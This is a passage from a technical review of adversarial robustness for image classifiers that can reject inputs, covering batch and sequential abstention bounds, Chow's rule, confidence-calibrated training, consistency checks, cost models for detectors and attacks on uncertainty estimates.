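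When Rejectron stops, h mislabels at most a share r of the batch among the accepted images. The perfectly correct classifier agrees with h on the training images, so if h were making more errors than that, step 2 would have found a disagreement larger than r. False rejections are rare because the algorithm never rejects a training image, and unattacked test images come from the same source. With n training images and n test images, both rates are at most

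r = √(2d · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of images to which its classifiers can assign labels in every possible combination. The bound holds even if the attacker knows everything and has unlimited computing power.

This is consistent with Tramèr's theorem, which assumes a fixed detector that can be run on any image. Rejectron's rule is fixed only after it processes the batch, and it limits the share of errors in the batch instead of protecting each image.

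The guarantee is of little use for deep networks as it stands. For a VC dimension d of 10, bringing r down to 5% takes about 145,000 training images and as many test images. For a dimension of one million, which a deep network can easily exceed, it takes nearly 30 billion of each. A better algorithm could not reduce these numbers much, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes both must grow in proportion to d/r². Step 2 also requires an exact search over all classifiers in the class. And if an attacker alters only 2% of a batch, all of those attacks can succeed within an error limit of 5%.

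A simplified version did work on handwritten letters. Goldwasser and colleagues took one misclassified example of each of eight letters, made 3,000 copies of each example with a single pixel slightly changed, and mixed the copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, which decides on each image separately, rejected 24% of this mixture and 21% of ordinary letters, so the attack barely raised its rejection rate. The simplified version, a classifier trained to tell test images from training images, could reject most of the copies and few ordinary letters. But this attack was easy to detect because the attacker made no effort to vary the thousands of near-identical copies.

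Access to the batch also helps classifiers that can't reject inputs. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) bounds their errors under limited perturbations. The bound grows linearly with the VC dimension, while the best earlier bound grew exponentially, but the new bound measures the learner against a less demanding standard.

#### When images arrive one at a time

Many systems must handle each input as it arrives instead of waiting for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies a version of this setting in which an attacker can insert any number of its own inputs among the natural ones. The learner sees the correct label after each round. It is penalized for every wrong label it predicts, but for rejecting an input only if that input is natural.

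The outcome depends heavily on whether the learner knows the distribution of natural inputs. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner who knows this distribution makes at most d · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3) mistakes over T rounds, with no more than two false rejections on average. For d = 10 and a million rounds, this limit is about 480 mistakes.

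A learner that doesn't know the distribution does much worse. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) prove that the total number of mistakes and false rejections must grow at least as fast as √T, even for some classes with a VC dimension of 1. Blanchard and colleagues extend this lower bound to higher VC dimensions and give an algorithm that matches it when the attacker fixes the inserted inputs in advance. The learner can trade one kind of error for the other, and if it balances them, both grow in proportion to √(dT). In the same example, that is about 3,200, up to a constant factor.

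Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural photographs, so the larger figure applies to image classifiers. Even that figure holds only if the class of classifiers under consideration includes a perfect one, and if the system learns the correct label after at least every image it accepts. A camera that reads road signs seldom gets those labels.

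## Classifiers trained to reject, and the price of rejection

Most of the detectors discussed so far work with a model trained only to classify. Some researchers instead train the classifier to give uncertain predictions on attacked images, so that a simple threshold will reject them. Whether this is worth doing depends on the consequences of a rejection, and many evaluations assume that rejecting an attacked image has no downside.

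A selective classifier returns either a label or a rejection. It usually computes an uncertainty score and rejects any input whose score is above a threshold. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) measures a selective classifier's performance by its coverage (the share of inputs it accepts) and its accuracy on those inputs. The selective error is the share of accepted inputs that it mislabels. A classifier that accepts 80 of 100 images and mislabels four of them has a coverage of 80% and a selective error of 5%. A stricter threshold usually lowers both, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other.

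### Chow's rule under attack

Suppose that a wrong label costs c_e, a rejection costs c_r and a correct label costs nothing. If the most likely label has probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p)·c_e on average. It is therefore best to reject when

1 − p > c_r / c_e

Chow's rule sets the chance of error above which a classifier rejects an image, based on how much worse an error is than a rejection. If an error is ten times as bad as a rejection, the rule rejects every image with more than a 10% chance of error. If an error is only twice as bad, the limit is 50%. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) counts Chow's 1970 paper among the foundations of the subject, and *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes him as the first to analyse the trade-off between errors and rejections.

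Nobody knows p exactly, so in practice people use the network's confidence instead. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that chooses the confidence threshold so that the selective error stays below a set level with high probability. The guarantee applies to images from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

At best, a confidence of 98% means that about 98% of the ordinary images that receive it are labelled correctly. An attacker looks for the other 2%, or creates new images that the classifier mislabels with the same confidence, and submits only those. The error rate on these images can be 100%, but Chow's rule still accepts them all because their confidence implies a 2% chance of error.

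Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, measured how much a confidence threshold helps on CIFAR-10. Their threshold rejected at most 5% of the correctly labelled images.

| Network and images | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unattacked | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Ordinary, ten-step PGD | 0.2% | 0.2% |
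| Adversarially trained, unattacked | 82.7% | 87.4% |
| Adversarially trained, ten-step PGD | 53.6% | 57.2% |

The threshold was useless against PGD on the ordinary network and helped by less than four percentage points on the adversarially trained one, even though this attack was not designed to produce confident errors.

### Training confidence to fade

Adversarial training trains a network to be confident of the correct label everywhere within the training budget, but sets no target for larger changes to the image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that the network can't sensibly extend this confidence to them, so adversarial images often lie just outside the budget. Their method, CCAT, teaches the network to lower its confidence as the change grows. They hoped its confidence would stay low for changes larger than any used in training.

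Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and leave half of them unattacked.
2. For each of the others, search within the budget ε for the change δ that gives some wrong class the highest probability.
3. Compute λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ, which falls from 1 for no change to 0 for a change that uses the whole budget.
4. Set the target to a blend of the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all K classes, with weight 1 − λ.
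5. Train the network on the unattacked images with their ordinary labels and on the attacked ones with the blended targets.

Stutz and colleagues use ρ = 10, so the target approaches an even spread across the classes very quickly as the change grows. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 41% for a change of a tenth of the budget and 10.1% at half the budget, compared with 10% for an even spread. On CIFAR-10 the training budget was 0.03, or about 7.7/255, so a tenth of it is less than one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

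The blended targets also remove a conflict in ordinary adversarial training. When two training images with different labels are exactly ε apart, adversarial training trains the classifier to predict both labels at both points, so at best it misclassifies the rarer image. Stutz and colleagues prove that CCAT can classify both correctly if λ is small enough at that distance.

#### Results at other sizes and in other norms

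They set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly labelled, unattacked images, then tested the method with seven kinds of attack, using up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps. Most of the attacks were adaptive, because they tried to maximise confidence in a wrong label. The table gives the error rate among images for which at least one version within the budget passed the threshold. The comparison network, trained on an equal mix of attacked and unattacked images, could also reject images.

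| Attack | House numbers, adversarial training | House numbers, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1, 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| ℓ0, 10 | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

CCAT did much better than adversarial training in the three norms it had not trained on. It also made fewer errors on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, misclassifying 6.7% of those it accepted, against 15.5% for adversarial training. But CCAT was mainly meant to give low confidence to images with larger changes, and it already failed to do so on CIFAR-10 in the original tests. At twice the perturbation limit used in training, its error rate was 92.4%, hardly better than that of adversarial training.

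On the house-number images, the strongest single attack run produced an error rate of 23.6% at the perturbation budget used in training. Taking the worst result for each image over all 84 runs raised the rate to 39.1%. Because the extra runs added so many errors, a better search would probably find still more.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) later trained CCAT with its original settings and attacked it by targeting each wrong class in turn, with several step sizes (*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*). They maximised the logarithm of the wrong class's probability, whose gradient does not vanish when the probability is close to zero, which may explain part of their success. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy with detection fell from 43.7% under the older attack to 27.7% under theirs. At 16/255 it fell from 38.2% to 8.8%, and on house numbers from 62.3% to 9.1%.

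The apparent resistance to larger ℓ∞ changes on these two datasets was therefore mostly due to a failure of the attack. Much more of the resistance remained on MNIST, with 75.5% at a budget of 0.4 after training at 0.3. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the tests in other norms, so the ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 figures in the table are weaker evidence.

#### The same network without its threshold

The CCAT network came last under every norm among the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues ranked. It had 0.0% robust accuracy at the standard ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets.

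Their test counts an attack as successful if any wrong class has the highest score, even with a probability of 11%. CCAT trains the network to give every class a probability of about 10% near the edge of the perturbation budget, so a tiny change to the image there can change which class scores highest. Training hardly penalises a wrong label in that region, because the confidence threshold is supposed to reject it.

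The 0.0% shows that the network has no protection without its threshold, so an operator who switched off rejection to avoid the inconvenience would make it easy to attack. Chen and colleagues' 27.7% is the figure to use for how many of the wrong labels are confident enough to be accepted, which the 0.0% doesn't show.

### Charging for rejections by perturbation size

Robust accuracy with detection counts a rejection as a failure only if the image is unattacked. A classifier can therefore score well by rejecting any image that differs at all from a natural one. CCAT comes close to doing this on MNIST. It rejects only 1.8% of unattacked digits, but for 99.3% of them Chen and colleagues found a change of at most 0.02 that causes a rejection. This follows from the training targets, because at 0.02, a fifteenth of the training budget, the target probability for the correct class is already down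 to 55%.

They propose to charge for rejections through a loss ℓ(r), where r is the size of the change. The loss is 1 for an unattacked image and never increases with r. Refusing a barely changed picture is a failure, because the classifier should have been able to label it, while refusing a heavily changed one may be the best available answer. They use two versions:

- a step loss, which is 1 for changes up to α₀ε and 0 for larger ones
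- a ramp loss, (1 − r/ε)^t, which falls smoothly to 0 at the full budget

With t = 2 and ε = 8/255, rejecting an image changed by 2/255 gives a loss of 0.56, and rejecting one changed by 6/255 gives a loss of 0.06. An accepted error gives a loss of 1, and a correct label gives a loss of 0. For each test image, the attacker picks the change within the budget that gives the largest loss. The total robust loss is the average of these largest losses over the test images.

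One curve contains the results for every such loss. Let s(α) be the share of images for which an attacker can cause either an accepted error within ε or a rejection within αε. At α = 0 this is the error rate that corresponds to robust accuracy with detection, and at α = 1 every rejection counts as an error. The total robust loss is s(α₀) for the step version and

t ∫ s(α)(1 − α)^(t−1) dα

for the ramp, with α running from 0 to 1. Someone who doesn't yet know what rejections will cost can measure the curve first and choose the loss later.

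#### Rejecting images near a decision boundary

Chen and colleagues' defence starts with an adversarially trained classifier and rejects every image close to one of its decision boundaries. Suppose the test images are all at least 6/255 from a boundary, and the defence rejects anything within 2/255 of one. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can't move an image into the rejection zone, so the classifier still labels it correctly. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can push an image across the boundary, but only by 2/255, so at worst the defence rejects it.

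Finding the exact distance to a boundary is infeasible, so the defence runs ten steps of PGD on each incoming image, within a radius of about 1.4/255, to try to change the predicted label. If the label changes, it rejects the image. Laidlaw and Feizi had suggested this kind of consistency check in 2019, and Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier uses the same idea. The check adds ten forward and backward passes per image, which is considerable computation for a system that has to act quickly.

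Chen and colleagues designed adaptive attacks with two different aims. Some look for an image that gets the same wrong label, with high confidence, both before and after the defence's own PGD. Others try to cause a rejection with as small a change as possible. They combined these with AutoAttack and kept the worst result for each image. These are their CIFAR-10 results, where the last column gives the step loss at 8/255 when rejections of changes up to 1.6/255 count as failures:

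| Defence | Unattacked images rejected | Robust accuracy with detection, 8/255 | Robust accuracy with detection, 16/255 | Step loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES without rejection | 0% | 48.7% | 15.2% | 0.51 |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 9.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% | 0.50 |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 27.7% | 8.8% | 1.00 |
| TRADES with the consistency check | 9.6% | 57.1% | 21.9% | 0.43 |

The consistency check is modestly better than a confidence threshold under attacks built to defeat it, gaining about seven percentage points when both reject the same number of unattacked images. CCAT's loss of 1.00 means that attackers could make it fail on practically every image.

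In their main tables, Chen and colleagues use α₀ of at most 0.1. At 8/255, that means changes of less than one intensity level, which an ordinary image file can't store. The conclusions also hold at 0.2, the value in the table here.

On MNIST, the choice of loss reversed the ranking of two defenses. With a step loss at α₀ = 0.05, the consistency check on an adversarially trained network scored 0.039, better than 0.061 for TRADES with a confidence threshold. With a linearly decreasing ramp loss, the consistency check scored 0.295 and TRADES 0.095. TRADES can label most digits correctly even after large perturbations, while the consistency check rejects many digits that were labeled correctly.

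An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working has an easier task. TRADES without rejection mislabelled 10.7% of MNIST digits under attack at a perturbation size of 0.3. With the consistency check, attackers could cause either a rejection or an error on 99.6% of the digits.

A rejection loss that falls with perturbation size measures how avoidable the rejection was, rather than its burden on the operator. Sending a rejected road sign to a human driver places the same burden on the operator whether the attacker changed the sign by 1/255 or 8/255. Because perturbation size is measured with a norm, the loss also fails to separate harmless changes from meaningful ones.

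### Other ways to build in rejection

#### Distributions over predictions

A Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the class probabilities. The distribution has one positive parameter αᵢ per class. The average prediction for class i is αᵢ/S, where S is the sum of the αᵢ. A larger S means less spread around that average. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give an average prediction of 50/50, but the first pair represents far more model uncertainty.

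*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) uses this freedom in a form of adversarial training. The network learns to predict the correct class on attacked images, but with more uncertainty than on natural ones. This is less drastic than CCAT, whose targets drop the correct label entirely at the full perturbation budget. The paper tested adaptive white-box attacks and reports that they needed more computation to succeed than against ordinary adversarial training. This is weak evidence of protection, because a slower attack still succeeds.

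Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, also train a network to output a Dirichlet distribution. During training, they search for the change to the image that most distorts the logarithms of the αᵢ, and they train the network to keep these logarithms stable. They compared this method, EV-AT, with six kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the entropy of the average prediction to decide which images to reject.

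Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all images that are both accepted and mislabelled, averaged over every possible coverage. It depends on accuracy as well as on how well the uncertainty orders the images. For an error rate e, a perfect ordering scores e²/2 and a random one e/2. Subtracting the perfect score leaves the part due to poor ordering, shown in the last column for AutoAttack at 8/255:

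| Training method | Robust accuracy | AUGRC | Perfect ordering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.6% | 12.3 | 11.7 | 0.6 |
| TRADES with AWP | 55.9% | 11.3 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 10.7 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Standard PGD training is the least robust of the four but ranks its errors best. This supports Sournac and colleagues' conclusion that a network can become harder to fool without becoming better at detecting its own errors. EV-AT ranks its errors almost as well as PGD training, and its robust accuracy is nearly four points higher.

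Even a small difference in ordering can matter. In another of their tests, TRADES with AWP could accept only 26% of attacked images at a 5% risk of error, although a perfect ordering would have let it accept more than half. The main tests use AutoAttack and PGD, which are not designed to lower the entropy, so these figures are best read as upper limits.

#### Coupled scores

Pang and colleagues start from true confidence, the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If a network's confidence in its predicted label is above one half, its true confidence is above one half exactly when that label is correct, because the probabilities sum to one. Rejecting images by true confidence would raise their adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 53.6% to 88.8%, but computing true confidence requires knowing the correct label.

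Pang and colleagues therefore train a small extra network A to estimate the ratio of true confidence to ordinary confidence, and multiply its output by the ordinary confidence to get the rectified confidence. Suppose A is never wrong by more than ξ/2, and the system rejects every image with an ordinary confidence of 1/(2 − ξ) or less. They prove that among the remaining images, the rectified confidence is above one half for every correct label and below one half for every wrong one.

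For a correct label the ideal ratio is 1, so A is at least 1 − ξ/2, and multiplying this by a confidence above 1/(2 − ξ) gives more than one half. A similar calculation covers wrong labels. The argument is weak because it assumes that A stays accurate on attacked images. An attacker will look for images where A is inaccurate, and estimating the ratio is much the same task as judging whether the label is right. If A always outputs one half, ξ is 1 and the required confidence is 100%, so the system rejects everything.

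Pang and colleagues tested their method against their own adaptive attacks and report consistent gains. Under Chen and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method had 48.8% robust accuracy with detection, slightly below the 50.0% for ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

Deep neural rejection, which Sotgiu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses features from several layers of the network and rejects images whose features are unusual for the predicted class. It needs no attacked images for training. Sotgiu and colleagues tested it with an adaptive white-box attack, and it did better than detectors that use only the last layer, which are a weaker baseline than adversarial training.

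#### Proofs that allow rejection

In 2021 Sheikholeslami and colleagues weakened the requirement for certified classifiers by adding a rejection class. For every change within the budget, the network must provably either keep the correct label or reject the input. They check this by computing, layer by layer, the range of values the network can produce from the permitted inputs. Chen and colleagues report that this gives better guarantees than certification without rejection, especially for large perturbations.

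The proof covers every attack within the budget, including adaptive ones. Chen and colleagues attacked a version of this classifier, which kept 46.7% at 8/255, but they had trained it without the certified bounds, so their result is not evidence about the proofs. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often an attacker can force a rejection, so a certified system that is safe from errors may still be easy to shut down.

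### When the costs change the choice

The table compares two invented defences on 100 images, one that labels every image and one that can reject images. For each image, the attacker causes an error if possible, and otherwise a rejection if possible. An error carries a penalty of 10, and a rejection carries a penalty of either 1 or 5.

| Budget | Defence | Correct | Rejected | Wrong | Total cost, rejection = 1 | Total cost, rejection = 5 |
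|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Labels everything | 88 | 0 | 12 | 120 | **120** |
| 0 | Can reject | 80 | 15 | 5 | **65** | 125 |
| 4/255 | Labels everything | 68 | 0 | 32 | 320 | **320** |
| 4/255 | Can reject | 40 | 48 | 12 | **168** | 360 |
| 8/255 | Labels everything | 48 | 0 | 52 | 520 | 520 |
| 8/255 | Can reject | 20 | 60 | 20 | **260** | **500** |

If rejections are cheap, the defence that can reject is better at every budget. If a rejection costs half as much as an error, it is better only at 8/255. In general it pays when

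c_r / c_e < errors avoided / images rejected

which comes to 47%, 42% and 53% at the three budgets. This is Chow's rule applied to a whole defence. It replaces the network's own probabilities, which an attacker can manipulate, with counts measured under attack. Those counts are only as good as the attacks behind them.

The share of attacked images also matters. With rejections at 5, the defence that can reject costs 5 more per 100 unattacked images and saves 20 per 100 images attacked at 8/255, so it is worth having only if attackers alter more than a fifth of the images. An operator facing fewer attacks could loosen the threshold instead, but the classifier would then make more errors under attack.

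The same calculation works for TRADES with Chen and colleagues' consistency check. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, the check rejects 9.6% and cuts accepted errors from 17.9% to 12.4% of all images, so it is worthwhile if a rejection does less than about 57% as much harm as an error. At a perturbation size of 8/255, attackers can cause errors on 51% of images without the check and on at most 43% with it. With the check, they can cause either an error or a rejection on 54%. The threshold therefore rises from 57% to about 75% or higher.

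## Graded failure in systems that decide without human review

Some systems act on an image classifier's output without anyone checking the image first. A cash machine can read the amount on a cheque and pay it out, and a car can brake for an object detected in its camera images. Since no known defence stops every attack, the designers of such a system may hope that it will at least fail gradually. The value of gradual failure depends mostly on who chooses the size of the attack and what the system does with images it refuses to label.

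### Three kinds of graded failure

A classifier can fail by degrees in three ways:

- Its accuracy falls gradually as the perturbation budget grows.
- It rejects attacked images before it starts to mislabel them.
- Its first errors are mild, and only larger changes cause severe ones.

A classifier can have any one of these properties without the others. An adversarially trained network loses accuracy gradually, but its training does not make it more likely to mistake a stop sign for a give-way sign than for a speed limit sign. CCAT, which Stutz and colleagues designed to reject attacked images, has no robust accuracy at the standard perturbation budgets without its rejection threshold.

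In *An Investigation of Bounded Misclassification for Operational Security of Deep Neural Networks*, Sengupta, Dudley and colleagues (2018) argue that a classifier's errors should be mild, and that people should judge it by the decisions that follow from its labels. A drone that mistakes a school bus for a taxi will still leave it alone, but it may attack the bus if it mistakes it for an enemy tank. Their main example is a cash machine that reads a cheque one digit at a time. If a few dots of ink make it read the 1 in $100 as a 9, the bank loses $800, but if it reads a 2, the bank loses $100.

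To measure how bad an error is, they link neighbouring digits in a graph and define the similarity of two digits as

s(i, j) = 1 − (number of steps from i to j) / 8

The similarity of the digits 1 and 2 is 0.875, and that of 1 and 9 is 0.125. For photographs, similarities come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. A golden retriever has a similarity of 0.333 to a Labrador, 0.111 to a cat and 0.0625 to a beer bottle. A classifier meets a bound b if every label it gives has a similarity of at least b to the correct one.

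Sengupta and colleagues tried to train a network to meet such a bound with the loss

L = −Σ log pⱼ, summed over the digits j with s(k, j) ≥ b

where k is the correct digit and pⱼ is the network's probability for digit j. With b = 0.8, the permitted answers for a 4 are 3, 4 and 5. As written, this loss is smallest when the network gives each of the three a probability of one third, so nothing in it favours the correct digit. That may explain some of the accuracy the method lost.

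On unattacked MNIST digits, the new network's errors moved closer to the correct answer, and its accuracy fell only slightly. With random noise added, its errors stayed close, but its accuracy was 17.5%, compared with 40.8% for an ordinary network. Under attack, the new network got 13.8% right and the ordinary one 1.8%. Many of the new network's errors under attack were 3s and 8s, often outside the permitted range, and Sengupta and colleagues had no good explanation for this. They call the results inconclusive. Because the bound failed in the only test with an attack, the results provide little evidence that an attacked classifier makes mild errors before severe ones.

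Even a reliable limit on the severity of each digit error would protect a bank less than it seems to, because the attacker chooses which digit to alter. Misreading a 1 as a 2 in the thousands column costs the bank $1,000, while misreading a 1 as a 9 in the units column costs only $8. An attacker who can cash eight cheques with mild errors of $100 each also gains as much as from one cheque with a severe error of $800.

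The idea works better for a system with only a few possible actions. A car that stops for both dogs and cats still stops if it mistakes one for the other. For this car, a robustness curve that counted only the errors that change its action would be more informative than the usual one.

### The case for taking people out of the loop

Gradual decline and early refusal together suggest a tempting argument for full automation:

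1. The classifier labels slightly altered images correctly.
2. It rejects heavily altered ones.
3. A rejection does no harm.
4. The system is therefore safe without human review.

#### Small changes

The first premise holds only on average. Even for RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network, 26.3% of test images are vulnerable at 8/255. An attacker with ten photographs of the same object can test them all on a copy of the network and submit whichever is easiest to alter. If each photograph had an independent 26.3% chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one was vulnerable would be 1 − 0.737¹⁰, or 95%.

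#### Large changes

The second premise is even weaker, because a large enough change can make the network confident of the wrong label, which lets the attack pass an entropy detector. Detectors trained against such attacks do better, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier still missed more than half of them.

The attacker also chooses the size of the change. If attackers have a reason to keep their changes small, a robustness curve that falls slowly suggests that most attacks will fail. Without such a reason, a rational attacker uses the largest change available, and the rest of the curve is irrelevant. If the largest available change is 8/255, a network whose accuracy slides from 92% to 43% between 0 and 8/255 is no safer than one that stays at 92% up to 7/255 and then drops to 43%.

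Suppose instead that each extra 1/255 of perturbation carries a penalty for the attacker, such as a higher risk of being noticed. The small network from *Towards One-for-All Robustness* loses accuracy almost linearly, by about six percentage points for each 1/255. If a wrong label is worth 100 to the attacker, each 1/255 adds about 6 to the expected gain. If the penalty is smaller than that, the attacker should use the full 8/255. If it is larger, the gradual decline helps by making any attack unprofitable.

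Larger changes have disadvantages for attackers in some settings. Someone who paints over a road sign may be caught, and someone who uploads a banned picture wants viewers to recognise it. But attackers usually keep changes small because a person might see them. Without human review, that risk disappears, along with much of the protection that a gradual decline could offer. Gradual decline is still useful against fog, dirt and poor cameras, because their effects aren't designed to exploit the classifier's weak points.

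### What a rejection costs

The third premise, that rejection is harmless, depends on what happens to the rejected images. Suppose a system handles 10,000 images a day, 100 of them attacks. Every attack that gets past the detector causes an error with a loss of 100 units, and the classifier makes no other errors. The detector wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,900 ordinary images, or 495 a day.

A rejection costs 2 if a reviewer can settle it quickly. It costs 20 if there is no reviewer and the system has to turn a customer away or stop a machine. The total daily costs are:

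| Detector | Rejection costs 2 | Rejection costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Catches 90% of attacks | 2,170 | 12,700 |
| Catches 20% of attacks | 9,030 | 18,300 |

With 90% detection, ten attacks get through and cost 1,000. The system also rejects 585 images (90 attacks and 495 ordinary images), which costs 1,170 with a reviewer or 11,700 without one. The detector therefore cuts total losses by nearly four fifths when there is a reviewer but increases them when there isn't. It reduces losses only if a rejection costs less than about 15, or about 4 with 20% detection.

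Chow's rule gives the same result when rejections carry the higher penalty, since it requires that more than 20% of the rejected images would have caused errors, and here only 15% would have.

A detector with fewer false rejections would help, but it usually catches fewer attacks. On CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier caught 43% of attacks with about 5% false rejections, and 22% with 1% false rejections. In this example, if a rejection costs 20, the verifier's daily cost would be about 16,500 at the first setting and 10,200 at the second, both higher than the cost of having no detector. With cheap review, the costs would be about 6,800 and 8,000, so the verifier would be worth having and the first setting would be the better choice.

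These figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes. In the system with 90% detection, they would see more than five harmless images for every attack, which makes it easy to start approving everything. If they wrongly approved half of the attacks sent to them, the daily cost would rise from 2,170 to 6,670, which is still less than 10,000 but removes most of the detector's benefit.

Whether a detector reduces losses also depends on the number of attacks. The detector with 90% detection breaks even at about 137 attacks a day when a rejection costs 20, and at about 11 when it costs 2. At the higher cost, an operator who faces 100 attacks a day would lose less without a detector, but a system on which every attack works is likely to attract more of them. At 1,000 attacks a day, the losses would be 100,000 without a detector and 37,000 with one, even at the higher cost.

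### Repeated attempts

The cost example gives each attacker only one try. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A detector and classifier that together stop 98% of attempts leave the attacker a 2% chance of success each time. The chance of at least one success is 6% over three attempts, about 50% over 35, and 87% over 100.

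Retries can cancel out the benefit of a good detector. Suppose each of the 100 attackers in the cost example keeps trying until one attempt gets through. With 90% detection, this takes ten attempts on average, nine of which are rejected. All 100 attackers eventually succeed and cost the operator 10,000, the same as without a detector. The operator also pays for 900 rejected attacks and 495 rejected ordinary images. Even with cheap review, the total is 12,790, compared with 2,170 when each attacker tries only once.

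Repeated attempts are not always independent. A deterministic detector always gives the same answer for the same image, so the attacker has to change the image before trying again. If the detector makes random choices, such as which dropout units to use, the attacker can resubmit the same image until a random draw lets it through. Keeping these choices secret makes a single attack harder, but the randomness becomes a weakness if the system allows many attempts.

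An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula suggests. Even a refusal with no explanation shows which side of the threshold an image falls on, and a decision-based attack can use these answers to adjust the image step by step towards one that passes. NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for recent black-box attacks is for classifiers in general. A detector may raise that number, but an attacker can easily automate a thousand submissions if the system doesn't limit them.

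One remedy is to limit the number of attempts and send the case to a person after two or three rejections. This works only if the system can tell that the attempts come from the same source, which is easier at a bank than on a website where anyone can open new accounts. The limit also affects honest users. If false rejections were independent and occurred at a 5% rate, only about one honest user in 8,000 would be rejected three times in a row. In practice, a worn document or an unusual face may be rejected every time, so the same people will reach the limit repeatedly.

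### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker can also do damage without causing any wrong labels. NIST's 2025 terminology, as the OECD summarises it, sorts attacks by whether they violate a system's availability, integrity or privacy. Most attacks on classifiers violate integrity by making the system give a wrong answer. When a system rejects uncertain images, an attacker can also violate its availability by making it uncertain about every image.

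#### Raising and lowering uncertainty

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) defines two attacks on a model's uncertainty estimate. An underconfidence attack looks for the change δ within the budget that maximizes the uncertainty U(x + δ), and an overconfidence attack looks for the one that minimizes it. Neither objective depends on whether the label is right.

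One example is a program that outlines tumours in medical scans and marks the cases where a doctor should look more closely. An attacker who raises the program's uncertainty gives the doctor unnecessary work. Another example is a program that counts people in a crowd from surveillance video and reports how reliable the count is. If bad weather makes the count too low and an attacker lowers the reported uncertainty, the police may trust the count and miss a dangerous crowd.

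Lowering uncertainty is easier when the attacker doesn't need to change the label, because the image doesn't have to cross a decision boundary. Ledda and colleagues' attack pushes every sampled prediction towards the class the network already rates as most likely. In their experiments, attacks aimed only at uncertainty manipulated it more effectively than attacks that also had to cause an error. An attacker can use this when the system already misclassifies the image and only its uncertainty would keep it from acting on the mistake.

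They described the underconfidence attack but tested only the overconfidence one. Chen and colleagues' attacks on the consistency check suggest that forcing rejections can be easy.

In the cost example, suppose someone adds 2,000 images a day that the detector will reject. Rejections rise from 585 to 2,585 a day, which adds 4,000 to the daily cost with cheap review and 40,000 without it. If the reviewers can handle only 600 images a day, the operator has to delay the rest, refuse them all or accept some of them unseen. Accepting images unseen or loosening the threshold would let real attacks through, so an attacker could use a flood of rejections to prepare for an ordinary attack.

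#### Whether adversarial training helps

In a later study, *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues examine whether training against attacks that cause wrong labels also protects the uncertainty estimate. They measure an image's uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can produce within the perturbation budget.

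Their theory covers two classes and ideal training on unlimited data. Let z be the true probability that an image belongs to the first class, since some pictures are ambiguous, and let β be the amount of probability that an attack can move from one class to the other. Ordinary training leads the network to predict z. Adversarial training leads it to predict

α = z − β(2z − 1)

which is closer to one half. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the prediction is 0.82, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47 nats. The adversarially trained network is thus less confident about ordinary images than it should be. Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training also narrows the uncertainty span, and they support this with tests of robust RobustBench models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They conclude that these models need no separate defence against common attacks on uncertainty.

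That conclusion is a little too optimistic for a system that rejects images. A narrow span keeps an attacker from moving any one image's uncertainty very far, but a threshold has to separate right answers from wrong ones. If their uncertainties are close together, a small movement is enough to swap their order. Sournac and colleagues found that some robust networks were worse than others at ranking their own errors. Adversarial training probably makes floods and false confidence harder to produce, but the span alone doesn't measure how well a threshold will work under attack.

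#### Reordering confidence

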